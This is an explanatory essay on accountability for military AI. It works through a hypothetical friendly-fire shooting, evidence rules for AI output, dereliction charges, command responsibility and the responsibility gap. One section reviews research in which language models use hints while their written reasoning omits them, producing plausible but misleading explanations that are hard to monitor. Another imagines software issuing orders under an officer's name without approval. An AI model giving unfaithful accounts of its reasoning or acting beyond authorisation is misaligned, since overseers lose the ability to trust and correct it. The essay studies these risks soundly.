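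Contracts should also require manufacturers to preserve old versions of the system and make their engineers available after an accident. Otherwise the officer investigating the airfield shooting could have a complete log of what the sergeant did but no way to make anyone explain the threshold.

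## What happens when the system's account is disputed?

Even if investigators recovered every log from the airfield shooting, the parties could still disagree. The sergeant might say the battery gave her misleading information, the contractor might say its software worked as designed, and the Army might say she should have checked. These claims involve four separate disputes, and evidence that settles one is often irrelevant to the others.

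| Dispute | At the airfield | Evidence that could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Is the record complete? | Whether the analyst sent a warning that is missing from the log | Gaps in the numbering of entries, and copies on the sender's machine |
| Was the classification correct? | Whether the aircraft was hostile | The wreckage and the flight plan |
| Does the explanation match what produced the output? | Whether speed, altitude and the missing transponder signal led to the label | Replays in which engineers vary one input at a time |
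| Who or what caused the error? | Whether the fault lay in the flight list, the new threshold, the sergeant's check or the order to use that mode | Version records, orders, training files and interviews |

The *Vincennes* recordings showed what the radar had tracked but not why the crew told the captain something else. The rival accounts of Minab agree that planners aimed at the school and differ on which error made it a target.

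Disputes over causation are usually the hardest to settle, because an accident can have several causes. The contractor could be right to blame the flight list, and the Army could also be right to blame the threshold. A replay can show which changes would have prevented the shot, but not who should have done better, because that depends on who had the duty and the means to prevent the error.

### Why a written explanation is weak evidence

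The battery's generated rationale was "Classified hostile on speed, altitude and absence of friendly identification." If a language model wrote that sentence, it predicted likely words rather than copying out the calculation behind the label. The sentence is even weaker evidence of that calculation if a separate program classified the track, because the language model might have had only the label and the track data.

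Researchers call an explanation *faithful* if it reflects how the model reached its answer. Most of their experiments examine the *chain of thought*, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) sets out three conditions: the reasoning must be sufficient to determine the answer, must include everything in the prompt that affected the answer, and must be necessary, so that changing the reasoning changes the answer. If something in the prompt affects the answer without appearing in the reasoning, the reasoning can look plausible and still misdescribe how the model reached its answer. For example, if the prompt for the command-post laptop included a note from the previous shift, "probably hostile", the model might base its answer on the note but write a paragraph about speed and altitude.

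Experimenters can test whether a model's explanation leaves out a cause of its answer by adding a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer without mentioning the hint, its explanation fails the test. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes other tests, such as replacing the reasoning with meaningless filler. If the answer stays the same, it probably didn't depend on the reasoning.

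*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Chen and colleagues that reasoning models, which write out long workings, acknowledged relying on a hint less than 20% of the time. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) tested 12 such models on 498 exam questions with misleading hints. In 10,506 cases a model gave the wrong answer that the hint suggested, and in 55.4% of those cases its working text and its visible answer diverged. The rate ranged from 19.6% to 94.7% across models. The models might have given some of these wrong answers without the hint. Still, the divergence is a good reason for a military log to keep the working text as well as the sentence the officer saw.

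But a false explanation does not prove that the answer was wrong. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistently clear link between unfaithful reasoning and incorrect answers. One of its measures of unfaithfulness did rise with the model's uncertainty about its answer, with correlations from 0.33 to 0.80, where 1 is a perfect correlation. An investigator could therefore be especially wary of explanations for answers the model was uncertain about, though a correlation of 0.33 is weak.

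These percentages do not transfer directly to a military system. None of the tests described here used one, and *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* reports that the difficulty of the task affects how much the written reasoning matters. Reasoning models also seem more faithful than other models, although *Lie to Me* (2026) notes that one study behind that claim tested only one type of hint. The same paper describes research in which models appeared faithful but omitted key factors, which made them hard to monitor. The battery's rationale omits the lowered threshold, so it has this weakness even if every word is true. A rationale is still useful as a list of inputs to vary in a replay.

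### Evidence that investigators can't get or can't read

The battery's threshold is probably classified, because an enemy who knew it could design a drone to stay below it. In some circumstances a military judge can substitute a summary for classified details. This works well if the details are incidental, but if the sergeant's defence is that the threshold was too low, a summary without the number may be useless to her. Letting a defence expert with a security clearance examine the classified details would be fairer, though the public would still learn very little.

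If an engineer admits in a confidential statement to safety investigators that the operator's display sometimes lags, the command's investigating officer may never see that statement, even though it would help the sergeant.

The contractor may also refuse to reveal how its software works. In testimony published by U.S. Courts (2026) for a January hearing, a witness asked whether OpenAI would have to turn over its training materials or source code if a case depended on its model's reliability. Even if a judge ordered that, the defence could not tell from the code alone why a trained model labelled a particular aircraft hostile. It would usually learn more by running the same version of the model with different inputs, which doesn't require seeing the code.

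Sometimes the investigators have the logs but only the supplier can interpret them. In *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, Wei and Shu (2026) describe a version of this problem, which they call "audit asymmetry": a military user sees the system's behaviour only through the supplier's documents and interfaces. They want the state to own a separate layer of software that records the model, version, prompts, rules triggered and human interventions. This is sensible, since the supplier has an interest in what the logs show. But their argument is conceptual, and they withhold the internal methods of their design, so readers cannot use the paper to check whether it works. The state would also need technical documentation for the logs and its own analysts to read them. In the 2025 Reaper crash, the Air Force had the logs but still sent them to the manufacturer for analysis.

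A command that investigates itself may have all the evidence and a motive not to look at some of it. A senior officer who approved the crew's training might appoint the investigating officer if nobody recognises that he has a stake in the result. An outside investigator helps, but less so if the findings go back to the command under investigation, as they did in the Minab inquiry.

### How courts treat a machine's output

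Few of these disputes will reach a court, but evidence law helps separate them. *Authentication* means showing that an item is what a party claims it is, such as the battery's log from that day. The party needs only enough evidence for a reasonable person to accept the claim. *Reliability* concerns whether the process that produced the item gives correct results, and a party offering expert testimony must show that it more likely than not does.

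Since December 2023, courts-martial have had rules that make electronic records easier to authenticate, according to *Amendments to the Military Rules of Evidence Since 1984* (Maggs, 2025). Under Military Rules 902(13) and 902(14), a qualified person can certify a record that an electronic system generated, or data copied from a device and verified by digital identification, such as a matching hash. The prosecution might then be able to introduce a system's log without calling an engineer. But the *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) explains that the corresponding federal certificate covers authenticity and does not guarantee reliability.

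The two ideas overlap in federal Rule 901(b)(9), which lets a party authenticate an output by showing that the process "produces an accurate result". According to *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, a memo for the committee that drafts the federal evidence rules warned that abolishing the rule could make simple machine records harder to authenticate.

Whether a logged label's accuracy matters also depends on what the label is offered to prove. If the sergeant's lawyer offers the label "hostile, 0.93" to show what she read before firing, it doesn't matter whether the label was correct. If a prosecutor in another case offers the same label to prove that an aircraft was hostile, its reliability becomes the main issue.

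Lawyers can't cross-examine the battery about its account. Courts normally exclude *hearsay*, an out-of-court statement offered as proof of what it asserts, partly because the other side can't question the speaker. Furman, the federal judge who chairs the committee, writes that the hearsay rule probably doesn't apply to AI output, because the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination, which an AI process can't undergo. The defence can still show that the software gave inconsistent results, introduce test reports or call its own expert. Under the committee's draft guidance, a judge should consider warning jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable just because a machine produced it.

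The defence can cross-examine the engineer who interpreted the log if the engineer testifies. In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), the Supreme Court limited experts' use of another analyst's findings in criminal trials. Lower courts disagree about how far that limit goes, but according to Furman, most seem to bar an expert from even relying on an absent analyst's report if the report counts as testimony. A prosecutor might therefore have to call the person who analysed the battery's log rather than a colleague who read the report.

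### The proposed rule on AI evidence

Under federal Rule 702, judges already test the reliability of AI output when an expert witness relies on it. It is less clear that they must do so when a party offers the output directly, or through a witness who "pressed the button" but doesn't know how the system works. Proposed Rule 707 would require the same showing of reliability when no expert testifies.

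The first version covered "machine-generated" evidence and exempted "basic scientific instruments", according to UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707*. The committee's revised draft covers "artificial intelligence" instead. It would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, and would require advance notice to the other side. The draft guidance suggests that judges examine:

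- whether the system has passed tests in conditions similar to the case
- what records it keeps and deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output
- whether evaluators independent of the developer have tested it
- whether the opposing party has learned enough about how and why it works.

If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, a judge should usually find that the party relying on it has not shown it to be reliable. An expert could overcome that finding by explaining how the system was trained and showing that its error rate is low. For the battery, tests on aircraft with working transponders would not be enough, because the dispute is about an aircraft whose transponder had failed.

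Rule 707 is not in force and may never be. National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish it for comment, with the Justice Department dissenting. The committee then held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2026). In May 2026 it decided not to advance the rule, and in June its parent committee sent the draft back for further study. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. At expert panels in October, speakers struggled to distinguish AI output from ordinary uses of software, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). By early November, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project on AI rules, according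 to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*.

Some objectors feared that the original wording would cover routine evidence such as location data and surveillance footage. Others feared that only wealthy parties could afford the experts. Some commentators thought there was no problem to solve yet, but the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association said that parties were already offering AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. That seems a good reason for some rule, but the revised definition of AI is still very broad. It covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for human-defined objectives. This would probably include the battery's software even if engineers had written every instruction by hand.

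It is unclear whether the new federal Rule 707 would apply in courts-martial. Under Military Rule 1102, most amendments to the federal rules also amend "parallel provisions" of the military rules after 18 months, unless the president decides otherwise. But the existing Military Rule 707 bars polygraph results, so the new federal rule would have no obvious parallel. Federal Rule 807 was also new when it carried over automatically in 1999, but Maggs shows that Rule 1102 did not mention parallel provisions at the time.

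A military judge could also apply the federal rule through Rule 101(b) of the *Military Rules of Evidence*, under which courts-martial turn first to the federal rules and the cases interpreting them when the military rules give no guidance. A prosecutor could reply that the military rules on experts and authentication already provide enough guidance. The president could end the argument by adopting the rule under another number. Otherwise, if the federal rule took effect in December 2029, the 18 months would end in June 2031.

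The rule might not matter much to the sergeant even then. A record of a button press is not the kind of conclusion an expert gives, so Rule 707 probably wouldn't cover it. It could cover AI software that analysed her actions and concluded that she had time to stop. These evidence rules apply to courts-martial, not to the command investigation that would probably come first.

### An approval that the operator disputes

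Suppose an enemy drone (track 41) and the friendly aircraft (track 42) are approaching the airfield. The log contains the entry "engagement approved, track 42". The sergeant says that her screen highlighted track 41 and that she approved the shot at the drone.

She could be right even if the log is genuine. Suppose the console highlights whichever track the computer ranks as the greatest threat. When the label on track 42 changed to "hostile", the computer selected that track and sent the screen a command to move the highlight. The log records which track the computer had selected when her button press arrived, not which track was highlighted on her screen.

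She pressed the button 0.9 seconds after the computer selected track 42. If the screen took longer than that to update, it still showed track 41 when she pressed. She would also have needed, say, 0.3 seconds to notice the change and stop her finger, so the screen had to update within 0.6 seconds for her to stop in time.

Investigators could put the same console under the same computing load and repeat the sequence 200 times. These results are invented:

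| Screen delay | What the sergeant would have seen | Replays |
|---|---|---|
| Under 0.6 seconds | Track 42, for long enough to stop | 80 |
| 0.6 to 0.9 seconds | Track 42, but too briefly to stop | 70 |
| Over 0.9 seconds | Track 41 | 50 |

Her exact claim, that the screen showed track 41 when she pressed, holds in 50 of the 200 replays (25%). But in 120 of them (60%), she would have had no real chance to avoid approving the wrong track. With no other evidence, an investigating officer deciding what most probably happened could reasonably conclude that she meant to shoot at the drone. A prosecutor trying to prove beyond reasonable doubt that she knowingly approved track 42 would have a weak case.

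A recording of the screen would settle the matter better than any replay, if its clock matched the log's. A voice recording of her telling the crew "engaging 41" might do the same. Complaints from other crews about a jumping highlight would make her account more plausible, as would a statement she gave before seeing the log. The launcher's log would add little, because the launcher got its track number from the same computer.

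If a soldier had filmed the screen on a phone, the prosecution might claim that the video was a deepfake, a convincing fake made with AI. The federal committee has drafted a rule for such claims but has not proposed it. Under the draft, the prosecution would need some evidence that the video was fake before the defence had to show that it was more likely than not authentic. Only 15 of 931 judges who answered a survey had seen a deepfake challenge, according to N+'s *OpenAI y Meta Advierten al Poder Judicial de EUA Sobre el Riesgo*. Such challenges may become more common, since an OpenAI policy adviser told the committee she doubted there would be a scientific way to detect AI-generated images in the future.

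### Whether the proposed remedies would help

A *tamper-evident log* makes later changes visible. The computer calculates a hash for each entry from the entry itself and the previous hash:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the new entry, hᵢ₋₁ is the previous hash and H is the function that calculates each hash. If someone changes an old entry, the later hashes no longer match. A person who controls the whole log could recalculate them all, so the battery would need to send its latest hash to an outside office at regular intervals. If it did so every minute, someone could still rewrite up to a minute of entries before the next hash went out.

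This would help if the sergeant suspected that someone had altered the log, but not in the example above, where every entry is genuine and the log never recorded what the screen showed. The Army would have to require the console to record its display, which is probably the most useful change for this kind of dispute.

Independent custody means that an office outside both the unit's command and the contractor keeps a copy of the records, so that neither could lose them or choose which parts to release. In combat, a constant radio link could reveal the battery's position or fail under jamming. The battery might therefore have to store its records and hand them over later, which leaves time for someone to damage them. The custodian would also need security clearances and a way to read the files without the contractor's help.

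A duty to record dissent would suit slower decisions best. At Minab, a record of each reviewer's doubts, and of who read them, could have shown whether anyone had warned about the school itself. The duty should also require whoever receives a warning to answer it. Staff might record a doubt about every target to protect themselves, or record none for fear of annoying a commander. The command could check for both by comparing the recorded doubts with the errors it later finds.

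The sergeant could not write down an objection in twenty seconds. Her console could have a button that marks a track as doubtful, and she could add her reasons afterwards. But investigators shouldn't treat an unpressed button as proof that she agreed with the label, especially if she had 0.9 seconds to press it.

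## How is duty enforced against the people who run the system?

Once investigators have worked out what the sergeant did, her commander must decide how to respond. His options range from a talk in his office to a court-martial that could send her to prison. After the *McCain* collision and the mistaken air strikes in Kunduz and Kabul, which together killed 62 people, commanders mostly chose the milder measures or took no action.

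### From counselling to court-martial

In its *Manual for Courts-Martial*, the Department of Defense (2023) places non-judicial punishment between administrative measures, such as a reprimand, and a criminal trial.

| Measure | What it does | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Counselling | Tells the person what she did wrong and how to improve | No proof of an offence |
| Reprimand | Formally criticises the person, often in writing | No proof of an offence |
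| Relief from command | Takes an officer out of a post but leaves the officer's rank | A superior's loss of confidence |
| Non-judicial punishment | Lets a commander punish a minor offence without a trial, for example with extra duty or lost pay | Proof that the offence more likely than not happened |
| Court-martial | Can convict, imprison and discharge | Proof beyond reasonable doubt |

Counselling and reprimands officially "are not punishment", and a commander may use them whether or not anyone broke the law, even after an investigation finds no crime.

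The sergeant could refuse non-judicial punishment and demand a court-martial, where the case against her would be harder to prove but the sentence could be much heavier. People serving on ships traditionally did not have that choice, although FEDweek's *Shipboard Sailors, Marines Can Refuse Non-Judicial Punishment* reports that the Navy now denies it only while a ship is operational.

A general angry about the lost aircraft could not order the battery commander to impose non-judicial punishment, but he could take the decision away from him. The general probably should, since the battery commander chose the battery's mode and might be at fault himself.

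Commanders generally have two years from the offence to impose this kind of punishment. For the strike on the school in Minab, they have until February 2028. (A later executive order, which appears in the Federal Register's *2024 Amendments to the Manual for Courts-Martial, United States*, amended this part of the manual, so some details may have changed.)

### Disobedience and dereliction

Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the criminal code for US forces, covers most of the ways in which someone could fail to oversee a machine. It contains three offences, whose elements The Orders Project's *A Sourcebook for Advising Military Personnel* (2025) reprints from the 2024 edition of the manual:

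- violating a general order or regulation, which requires that the order was in effect and that the accused had a duty to obey it and didn't. Not knowing about the order is no defence.
- failing to obey another lawful order, which requires that a member of the armed forces issued it, and that the accused actually knew of it, had a duty to obey it and didn't.
- dereliction of duty, which requires that the accused had a duty, knew or reasonably should have known of it, and failed to perform it, either wilfully or through neglect or "culpable inefficiency" (inefficiency with no reasonable excuse).

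Dereliction is probably the most useful charge, because the duty can come from a standard procedure or a custom of the service as well as from an order. The charge requires only ordinary negligence, meaning less care than a reasonably prudent person would have taken in similar circumstances.

A Marine officer challenged this standard in *United States v. Lawson* (U.S. Court of Military Appeals, 1993), appealing his conviction for dereliction over how he had posted his men in 1988, when one of them died. He argued that it was unfair to judge an officer's tactical decisions by simple negligence. But the courts have kept the standard. In 2018, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces held in *United States v. Blanks* that a court-martial could convict for negligent dereliction, an offence that military law had recognised since the code began. The test makes some allowance for combat, because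 the reasonably prudent person used for comparison would also have had only twenty seconds.

People who try hard but lack the ability to do a task are not derelict. The manual's example is a recruit who makes an earnest effort in rifle training and still fails to qualify. If the sergeant could never work the console properly, it makes more sense to ask who certified her.

The maximum penalty for negligent dereliction is three months' confinement and the loss of two-thirds of pay for three months. If the negligence caused a death, the maximum rises to 18 months' confinement and a bad-conduct discharge. If the dereliction was wilful and caused a death, the maximum is two years' confinement and a dishonourable discharge.

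### Three cases at the airfield

Suppose the analyst's warning that the track matched a friendly flight had reached the sergeant's console, and she fired anyway. If the battery's written orders required crews to hold fire after such a warning, and she knew of that requirement, she disobeyed an order. If she had never read the orders, a prosecutor could still charge dereliction and argue that she should have known. The case would then depend on whether the warning came early enough for a careful operator to act on it. Ten seconds before the shot would be enough time, but half a second probably would not.

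In another version, the battery correctly labels an incoming missile "hostile", but the sergeant doubts the label and holds fire. The missile kills two mechanics. If her orders left the decision to her, the court would ask whether her doubt was reasonable given what she could see, and would not convict her merely because the label was correct. But if her commander had ordered crews to engage every hostile track that was not on the flight list, and she had checked the list, she disobeyed him. If that order was lawful, acting on her conscience would not be a defense.

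Such an order would make it safer for operators to agree with the machine than to doubt it, because only those who overrode it would have to explain themselves. A commander who wants crews to question the machine's label should write down the grounds on which they may hold fire.

In the third case, a battery commander puts the system into use before his crew has trained on it. A prosecutor could start with the Army's duty to certify its operators. The directive's general demand for "appropriate care" would be less useful, because regulations that give only general guidelines may not be enforceable as orders. If the commander knew that the crew had not trained, his dereliction was wilful and he could face a longer sentence than the sergeant. To get the higher maximum sentence, the prosecutor would have to prove that the lack of training caused the death. That would be hard if trained crews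 also fired when investigators replayed the event on a simulator.

The commander might reply that brigade headquarters had told him to have the battery working by Friday and refused his request for more time. A written record of that request would help him and lead investigators to the officer who refused it.

### Refusing orders and reporting violations

Members of the armed forces must refuse an order to violate the law of war if the order is clearly illegal or they know it is illegal. The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* gives the example of an order to fire on shipwrecked people. Subordinates do not have to screen every order for legal problems, and they may presume that an order is lawful unless they have specific knowledge that it is not.

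The same idea protects people who obey orders. Obedience is a defence unless the accused knew the order was unlawful or a person of ordinary sense would have known. A sailor who launched a Tomahawk at the coordinates for Minab would normally have had no way to know the coordinates were a school's. On the available facts, this rule would protect the sailor, but it would give much less protection to an officer who knew the target list was out of date.

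A subordinate who disobeys an order does so at her own risk unless the order is patently illegal, and a military judge decides only later whether it was lawful. Wilfully disobeying a superior commissioned officer is punishable by up to five years' confinement, or by death in time of war.

The duty to report is broader than the duty to refuse. The Pentagon's law of war directive (DoDD 2311.01) requires service members, civilian employees and contractors to report possible violations through the chain of command, and a commander who receives credible information must pass it up. Those reporting can also go to a military lawyer or an inspector general, which matters if the commander is the suspect. Someone who knew of this duty and did not report a possible violation could face a dereliction charge.

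### Software has no rank

A software recommendation is not an order under Article 92, because no member of the armed forces issued it. An officer using targeting software can ignore its recommendation without disobeying anyone, although she may be derelict if a careful officer would have followed it. If she follows it and destroys a school, she can't claim that she was obeying orders. She would have to argue that she honestly and reasonably mistook the school for a base.

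An order that software only passes on still comes from the person who gave it. It can take any form and reach the subordinate by any route, as long as it is understandable. If a colonel approves a strike and software sends the order to the launcher crew, the crew has received the colonel's order.

The position is less clear if the software drafts and sends the message under the colonel's name without her approval. Arguably nobody has given an order, but the crew can't tell. They would probably have a good defence if they reasonably believed the order was hers and it wasn't clearly illegal. The colonel might have been derelict in letting software issue messages in her name. This problem is less far-fetched now that the Pentagon's 2026 targeting doctrine envisages AI that initiates actions. A record of who approved each message would help to solve it.

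The reporting duty also fits software poorly. Suppose the laptop repeatedly labels ambulances as military trucks, and an analyst catches the error every time. No one has violated the law of war, so the directive may not require her to report anything. A commander could close this gap with an order to report every serious misclassification. Anyone who knew of that order and ignored it could be charged under Article 92.

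### The *John S. McCain*, 2017

After a sailor accidentally moved the *McCain*'s steering control to another console, the crew believed the ship had lost steering. Steering was available throughout, according to the trade publication ISHN, and the accidental transfer was possible because the system was in a backup mode that removed a safeguard against such transfers.

The Navy punished people on the ship and higher in the chain of command. Two days after the collision, it relieved Vice Admiral Joseph Aucoin of command of the Seventh Fleet, following a series of accidents in the western Pacific. The ship's captain, Commander Alfredo Sanchez, faced charges that included negligent homicide, but in 2018 he pleaded guilty only to dereliction of duty. He received a reprimand, lost some pay and agreed to retire. The chief petty officer responsible for training also pleaded guilty to dereliction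 and lost a rank. The Navy announced non-judicial punishment for four other crew members.

NTSB's *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* gives the probable cause as the Navy's lack of effective oversight of the destroyer, which led to poor training and procedures. It lists the crew's errors and the backup mode as contributing factors. Aucoin's removal partly matches that finding, but only people from the ship are known to have been criminally convicted.

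### Kunduz, 2015

On 3 October 2015 an American AC-130 gunship fired on a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for nearly an hour, killing 42 people. The hospital was on the military's no-strike list, and the charity had repeatedly told officials where it was, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Pentagon disciplines 16 for deadly attack on Doctors Without Borders hospital* (2016). During the attack, aid workers and officials exchanged at least 15 calls and messages to try to stop it.

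CENTCOM (2016) said the crew had hit the hospital while aiming at an insurgent-controlled building about 400 metres away, and that nobody involved had known they were hitting a hospital. It attributed the mistake to human error, equipment failures and fatigue. Sixteen people, including a two-star general, received administrative or disciplinary measures. The Los Angeles Times reported that one officer was suspended from command, seven people were reprimanded, six were counselled and two were sent for retraining. Burns (2016), in *16 blamed for mistakes in deadly U.S. attack on Afghan clinic*, reported that these measures could stall or end careers, but nobody faced criminal charges.

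CENTCOM explained that people usually reserve the term "war crime" for intentional acts. This does not account for the lack of dereliction charges, which don't require intent. The American commander in Afghanistan had found that some of those involved broke the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict, and a negligent breach could have supported such a charge. There may have been good reasons not to bring one, such as the equipment failures, but the announcement did not discuss them. Physicians for Human Rights, an advocacy group, argued that the reported failures looked like gross negligence and called for criminal liability.

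The military also changed the equipment so that aircraft now have the no-strike list on board before they take off. This change would probably do more to prevent another strike like the one in Kunduz than reprimanding one more person.

### Kabul, 2021

Nobody received even a reprimand after the US drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021. US forces thought they were following a car bomber, but they killed Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid group, and nine other civilians, seven of them children.

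Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, investigated the US drone strike in Kabul and found a series of errors, including a failure to notice a child just before the strike (JURIST, *Military investigation finds US Kabul drone strike caused by errors*, 2021). He blamed "confirmation bias", the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes, and found no violation of the law of war (Babb, *US Military Will Not Punish Personnel Over Deadly Errant Strike in Kabul*, 2021). The generals who led Central Command and Special Operations Command recommended no discipline, and Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin accepted their advice.

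JURIST and Human Rights Watch (2021) report that Said found no *criminal* negligence, while an Associated Press story in the NZ Herald reports that he found no misconduct or negligence at all. The difference matters legally because a dereliction charge might still have been possible if he ruled out only criminal negligence, but would have had little chance if he ruled out all negligence.

Neither finding prevented a reprimand or counselling, which don't require an offence. The generals may have thought it unfair to single people out for errors that several had shared. But their own organisations had an interest in the operation they were judging. Human Rights Watch saw the outcome as part of a pattern of failing to respond to civilian harm.

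### Whether the blame falls too low

Critics complain that blame falls on whoever was nearest to the controls. The usual reply is that blame passes up the chain of command. Ray Ramos, who led a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009, gives an example in *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026). His snipers and machine-gunners reported enemy movement and he authorised them to fire, but they fired on the wrong location and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos recalls immediately telling his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his own.

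The three cases give the reply some support. The Navy removed an admiral, and the Kunduz measures applied to a general. None supports the simplest form of the complaint, in which a junior operator is punished while every commander escapes.

But blame rarely reached the people outside the chain of command who had designed the equipment, bought it or cut the training. A commentary on the USNI Blog accepted that "Command is Command" but pointed out that the probable cause of the *McCain* collision began well beyond the ship. Blaming more senior officers can even hide such causes, because dismissing an admiral seems to settle the matter.

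The Minab strike will be a harder test. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that it resulted from many small decisions rather than one catastrophic one (*Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school*, 2026). If so, each person may have behaved almost reasonably, and Article 92 has no offence of collective negligence. The best case for discipline would probably be against any senior officer who knew the intelligence was out of date and went ahead anyway, because that officer could foresee the combined effect.

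In the airfield case, the contractor's engineer who lowered the threshold for "hostile" would be even harder to hold accountable. A civilian working in an office in the United States is normally outside military law, so the Army would have to rely on its contract with her company. Article 92 would apply to an Army officer who accepted the update only if an order, regulation or procedure had made it his duty to check what the update changed.

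## Can a commander be guilty of what a machine did?

A commander charged with dereliction is accused of neglecting a duty, whereas one charged with a war crime would be accused of the killing itself. The attack drone is a better test of a war crimes charge than the airfield shooting, because mistakenly killing one's own pilot is not normally a war crime. Suppose the Army has fielded the drone, and a brigade commander sends several to search a square of ground for armoured vehicles. One of them hits a minibus that nobody picked as a target or wanted hit, and kills nine civilians.

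### What command responsibility requires

*Command responsibility* makes a superior criminally liable for subordinates' crimes that he failed to prevent or punish. One source is Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. Under *Article 86* (1977), in the International Committee of the Red Cross's treaty database, a subordinate's breach does not absolve superiors who knew of it, or had information from which they should have known, and did not do what they could to stop or punish it. Article 87 adds duties that apply before anything goes wrong. According to the *duty of commanders* entry in the Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law, commanders must prevent breaches, punish them where necessary, and make sure their troops know the law.

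Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), contains a more detailed version. The table applies the article's elements, as given in Public.Law's *Rome Statute*, to an ordinary atrocity and to the minibus.

| Element | A soldier murders prisoners | The drone hits the minibus |
|---|---|---|
| The accused is a military commander, or acts as one | Yes | Yes |
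| The forces were under his effective command and control | Yes, the soldier takes his orders | He controls the drone, but "forces" most naturally means people |
| Those forces committed a crime | Yes, murder | No, a drone can't form criminal intent |
| He knew, or should have known, that they were committing crimes or about to | Yes, if he had heard of earlier beatings | He knew that drones make mistakes, not that this one was about to |
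| He failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures | Yes, if he didn't arrest or report the soldier | Perhaps, if he set loose limits, but he can't prosecute a drone |

The case fails at the third element because the commander's guilt depends on somebody else's crime, and here nobody else committed one. Command responsibility still applies when a person uses the machine criminally. If a drone operator deliberately set the search area over a column of refugees, and the commander knew and did nothing, the commander could be guilty.

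A commander's knowledge would be hard to prove even if a court accepted the drone as a subordinate. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) cites the appeal of Tihomir Blaškić, a Bosnian Croat general, at the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The judges rejected negligence as a basis for command responsibility and required that the superior actually had information putting him on notice of offences. Article 28 of the Rome Statute deliberately sets a lower bar for military commanders with the words "should have known". But the commander must still have had reason to know of crimes that his forces were committing or about to commit, and a general awareness that drones make errors falls short of that. A fast machine may also do the harm before the commander gets any warning.

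Malik and colleagues nevertheless propose that a commander be held responsible if he should have known the *category* of acts the system would carry out. That may be a good rule for a future treaty, but it is not what Article 28 now provides, because it replaces "crimes" with "acts" and "forces" with "system".

Civilian superiors are even harder to convict. A defence official can be convicted only if they knew of the crimes or "consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated" them, according to the part of Article 28 reprinted in CJAD's *Superior / subordinate relationship (military)*. Lawyers also disagree about whether the superior's failure must have caused the crime. A commenter on ICC Forum argues that this is not required.

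Both treaties have limited reach over Americans. The United States signed Additional Protocol I but never ratified it, according to Wikiwand's *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*, and it has not joined the Rome Statute. The ICC claims the power to try Americans for crimes committed on a member state's territory, but the United States disputes this. Iran is not a member either, so the strike on the school in Minab would normally fall outside the court's jurisdiction.

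### The responsibility gap, premise by premise

The philosopher Andreas Matthias coined the term "responsibility gap" in 2004. According to *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), he argued that manufacturers usually answer for their products' faults but cannot foresee or control what a learning machine will do. Society must then either ban such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of their actions. In 2007 the philosopher Robert Sparrow applied the argument to weapons and concluded that blaming the programmer, the commander or the machine would be unfair or pointless. Human Rights Watch's 2015 report *Mind the Gap* reached a similar conclusion through criminal and civil law.

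Put together, the argument runs:

1. People are responsible only for what they can foresee and control.
2. Nobody can fully foresee or control what a sufficiently autonomous machine will do.
3. The machine cannot be responsible either.
4. So when it wrongly kills someone, nobody is responsible.
5. It is wrong to use a weapon if nobody can answer for the deaths it causes.

Premise 1 is too strict as a general rule. A soldier who lays an unmarked minefield beside a village can't foresee which villager will step on a mine, but he is plainly responsible when one does. Civil courts reason similarly. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites cases in which a defendant had to foresee the kind of harm, but not exactly how it happened. Criminal courts require more, especially for war crimes. So the premise is roughly right about convictions at the ICC, but mostly wrong about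 moral blame and compensation.

How far premise 2 holds depends on the machine. The Phalanx gun doesn't learn. If engineers freeze a recognition model before testing it, they can estimate how many vehicles in a thousand it will get wrong, though not what it will do with a particular one. Larger systems are harder to predict. *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military* (Zampaglione and Sanchez Miguel Castro, 2026) warns that the parts of a battle-management system can interact in ways nobody programmed, which could corrupt its goals and misdirect weapons. A commander who knows this has a strong reason not to use the system near civilians, and its unpredictability counts against him if he does.

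Premise 3 is hard to dispute, because a court can't deter a drone or make it regret anything. Blycha and colleagues note that the states in the UN treaty on conventional weapons have agreed that accountability cannot pass to machines. That agreement rules out blaming the drone, but it doesn't create a penalty for anyone else.

The last premise is a moral claim, and war already includes deaths for which nobody is to blame. A missile with a hidden factory defect can veer into a house even though everyone involved was careful. Sparrow could reasonably reply that such accidents are exceptional, whereas autonomous weapons would routinely kill people with nobody to blame. The strength of that reply depends on how often the weapons go wrong and how often somebody was careless beforehand.

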